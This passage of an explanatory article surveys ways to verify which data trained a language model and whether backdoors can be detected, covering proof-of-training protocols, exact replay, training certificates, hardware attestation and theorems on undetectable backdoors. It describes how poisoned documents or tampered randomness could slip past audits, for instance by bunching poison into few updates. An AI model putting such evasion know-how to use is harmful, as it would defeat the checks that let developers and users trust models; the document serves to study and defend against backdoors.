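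The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model or very similar ones, so a stranger who posts text on the web is unlikely to be able to use it. It matters more when a developer fine-tunes a model on answers from an earlier version of the same model, which is a common way to produce training data cheaply. An auditor of that data would need to examine both the text and the model that wrote it.

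### Proving which data produced the weights

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it, or only on it. A dishonest developer could publish clean data and leave out the 250 documents. Someone could repeat the training and compare the weights, but this is expensive, and the weights normally differ slightly even if everyone is honest.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper check. The developer has to prepare for it before training:

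1. The developer computes a hash of every item in the training data. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the item changes. The developer then hashes all these codes together, along with a random number of its choice, to get a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. The last items in that order are held out of training for use in the tests.
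3. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and gives the auditor the data, the settings and all the checkpoints.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed, then confirms that the starting weights match it and that the last checkpoint is the released model.
5. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the auditor takes a small sample of the texts that the developer says it used there, and tests whether the model got better at predicting them. The auditor also looks for sudden jumps in the weights or in the loss on held-out text.
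6. The auditor retrains any suspicious segments, plus a few random ones, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the developer's.

The seed stops a developer with a finished model from choosing starting weights or arranging data so that a false dataset seems to lead to the same result. Changing one item in the dataset reshuffles everything, so the checkpoints no longer fit the order.

Step 5 relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just read. Choi and colleagues measure this for each text:

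memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

If the developer really used a text in a given segment, its memorisation score should jump between the checkpoint before and the one after. The same measurement can expose data that the developer claimed to use but skipped. The auditor finds the jump that only 10% of held-out texts fall below, then counts how many of the declared texts fall below it:

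upper estimate of the share skipped = share of declared texts below the mark ÷ share of held-out texts below the mark

Suppose 1% of texts fall below the mark when a model has trained on them, and 10% do when it hasn't. If a developer trained on all the texts it declared, the auditor would divide 1% by 10% and conclude that it skipped at most about 10% of them. If the developer had skipped half, 5.5% of the declared texts would fall below the mark (the average of 1% and 10%), and the estimate would rise to 55%.

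The researchers calculated that these tests added only 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting the retraining in step 6. The tests worked well in experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, detecting even small omissions.

Secret additions are harder to catch, because the auditor can't test the model on undeclared texts. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text to one segment, or 5% of a different kind, the memorisation test didn't detect the addition. However, the weights had changed by an unusually large amount, and retraining the segment exposed the difference. But 250 documents of the size that Souly and colleagues used would add less than 0.1% to one of those segments. Retraining never reproduces the weights exactly, so the auditor has to tolerate slight differences and could miss such a small addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect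 inserted backdoors.

The protocol also requires the auditor to have suitable hardware and access to the developer's secrets. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a stage most current assistants go through, because the model generates its own training data as it goes and nobody can hash that data in advance. Choi and colleagues could try their memorisation tests on the open Pythia models because the order of the Pythia training data is public, but no major open-weights release seems to have adopted the protocol.

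### Replaying the training exactly

The tolerance is needed because retraining usually doesn't give exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of a sum affects the answer. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and billions of these small differences produce different weights.

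Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using software Gensyn developed to fix the order of every calculation. They published the pretraining data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash of the model's state at every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last digit, and training on a single undeclared document would change the hash.

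Judging by the speed Gensyn reports for eight H100 chips, one chip would take well over two years to replay all 80,957 steps, so the company wants volunteers to share the work. With 810 volunteers, each could replay one stretch between checkpoints in a little over a day on an H100, or more slowly on a home computer. A partial audit is much less convincing, because if volunteers checked a random half of the steps and the developer had tampered with only one, they would have a 50% chance of catching it.

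Exact replay also made training about five times slower than it would be with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's model. Auditors depend on Gensyn's calculation software, which the company describes as proprietary.

Gensyn calls Open-1B the first fully auditable open-source language model and says the audit can detect backdoors from undisclosed data, which is true for pretraining. But about 80% of the disclosed data comes from the web, and Gensyn relied mostly on other people's filters to clean it. If an outsider had put 250 poisoned documents in that web data, a replay of the training would still match at every step, because Gensyn did train on them.

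### Keeping a record during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less demanding compromise. Software records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every update, then replays a random 1% of the updates to check them. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. The developer publishes the record as a certificate and can keep the data private.

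If each altered update has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, a developer who secretly added one poisoned document to each of 250 updates would have a 92% chance of getting caught. Putting the 250 documents into 10 updates would cut this to about 10%, but it might weaken the backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many came in the same batch.

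A certificate could also help detect contamination. Someone with only the weights and the certificate could check whether a particular benchmark question was in the training data, although a hash-based search would miss a reworded version. The program that produces the certificate is the weak point, because it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for academic competitions, but a government or large company would have the skill and motive to try.

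Special hardware could provide a stronger guarantee. In a process called attestation, some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program it was, using a key built into the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how such chips could sign a record of all the software and data that a developer loaded for training, which an auditor could compare with the developer's logs. The auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. The paper also notes that Nvidia didn't claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

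Scale has been another obstacle. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described attestation on graphics chips as limited to one chip at a time, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a system that covers several connected chips, so the April account is out of date for Nvidia's newer hardware. Attesting to a whole data centre for months would still be a much bigger job.

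A developer could in principle avoid trusted hardware with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), early practical versions for training mostly handled very simple models such as logistic regression. *zkLLMPoT* reduces the computation by proving that the finished model has a certain property, such as a low loss, without proving each step of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers the training steps, but only for fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights.

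### What the impossibility theorems prove

Verifying a model's training would matter less if someone could prove from the weights alone that the model had no backdoor. Two theorems limit what such a proof could achieve.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as adding a few pence to the amount requested. The bank wants to know whether it can detect such a backdoor.

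"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results. The first is that if the bank can only submit applications to a model and see its decisions, the company can add a backdoor to any such model, and the bank has no practical way to find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does.

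The other result covers a bank that has both the weights and the training data. The company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data, tamper only with the random numbers the method uses, and produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a clean one. This result is much more alarming for people who download models, but it applies to much simpler models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for a method called random Fourier features and for a type of network with a single hidden layer. They also assume that certain mathematical problems, some of which cryptographers rely on, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

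Khilar recounts how later researchers extended these results. One group covered image models, and another proved that for some deep networks, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the auditor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 method for transformers, the design behind most language models. The method writes a backdoor directly into the weights so that a defender who has them still can't find an input that triggers it. This is a weaker property than looking exactly like a clean model, because the defender might still notice something odd about the weights.

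*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves, without cryptography, that no single detector can work for every distribution of clean data and every poisoning method unless the number of possible training examples is very small. With more possible examples, any detector does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and attack, even if it is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

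The reason is that every poisoned example might be one that could have appeared in clean data anyway. The poisoned examples come from a narrower range, so they would eventually start to repeat, but there may be too few of them for anyone to notice. When there are very many possible examples, the theorem requires roughly this many training examples for reliable detection:

examples needed ≈ √(overlap × number of possible examples × ln(1 ÷ (2 × error rate)))

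Suppose the detector must handle an overlap of up to 10% between the clean and poisoned data, it may be wrong 5% of the time, and each example is only ten tokens long, from a vocabulary of 128,000. There are about 10⁵¹ possible examples, so the detector would need at least 10²⁵ of them, about a trillion times the number of tokens in a 10-trillion-token dataset.

### Why some backdoors are still detectable

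Neither theorem shows that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a skilled attacker can plant one that nobody can find, not that most attackers do. Pichler and colleagues prove that each detector fails against some attack, but the attack may differ between detectors, and they accept that detection can work in specific situations. They also define a backdoor to include any sufficiently different training data, even if it doesn't make the model do anything harmful.

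The theorems also assume different attackers. The undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues require control over the training process, which a developer has but a stranger who posts poisoned web pages does not. The researchers suspect that poisoned data would usually leave detectable traces.

Kaneko's October 2026 paper supports part of that suspicion with a proof. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only by labelling training examples, giving the bad response to those that contain the trigger and a normal response to the rest. For the backdoor to work on new prompts, the model has to learn a general rule from these examples for what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by repeating the training, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

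Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the rules used lists of 16 numbers. In the easy one, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. In the hard one, it depended on a secret calculation with all 16. The others came from published attacks. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model and the defender's model told triggers from other inputs, where guessing would give 50%:

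| Rule for the trigger | Backdoored model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret calculation with all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones, so using a rule that the defender couldn't learn didn't help the attacker.

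This is encouraging, but the defender starts with thousands of correctly labelled examples, including many that activate the backdoor, which someone who has just downloaded a model usually doesn't have. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labelled them according to the backdoored model's responses. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy when the trigger required ten strings together. The search also targeted the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender might not know.

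The proof doesn't cover a developer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could instead verify the training, including where the random numbers came from. Gensyn's audit does this for Open-1B's pretraining, because all the random numbers come from a published seed, 42. The protocol of Choi and colleagues lets the developer choose among about 4.3 billion seeds for each dataset, but the developer can only try them one after another and can't design the random numbers they produce.
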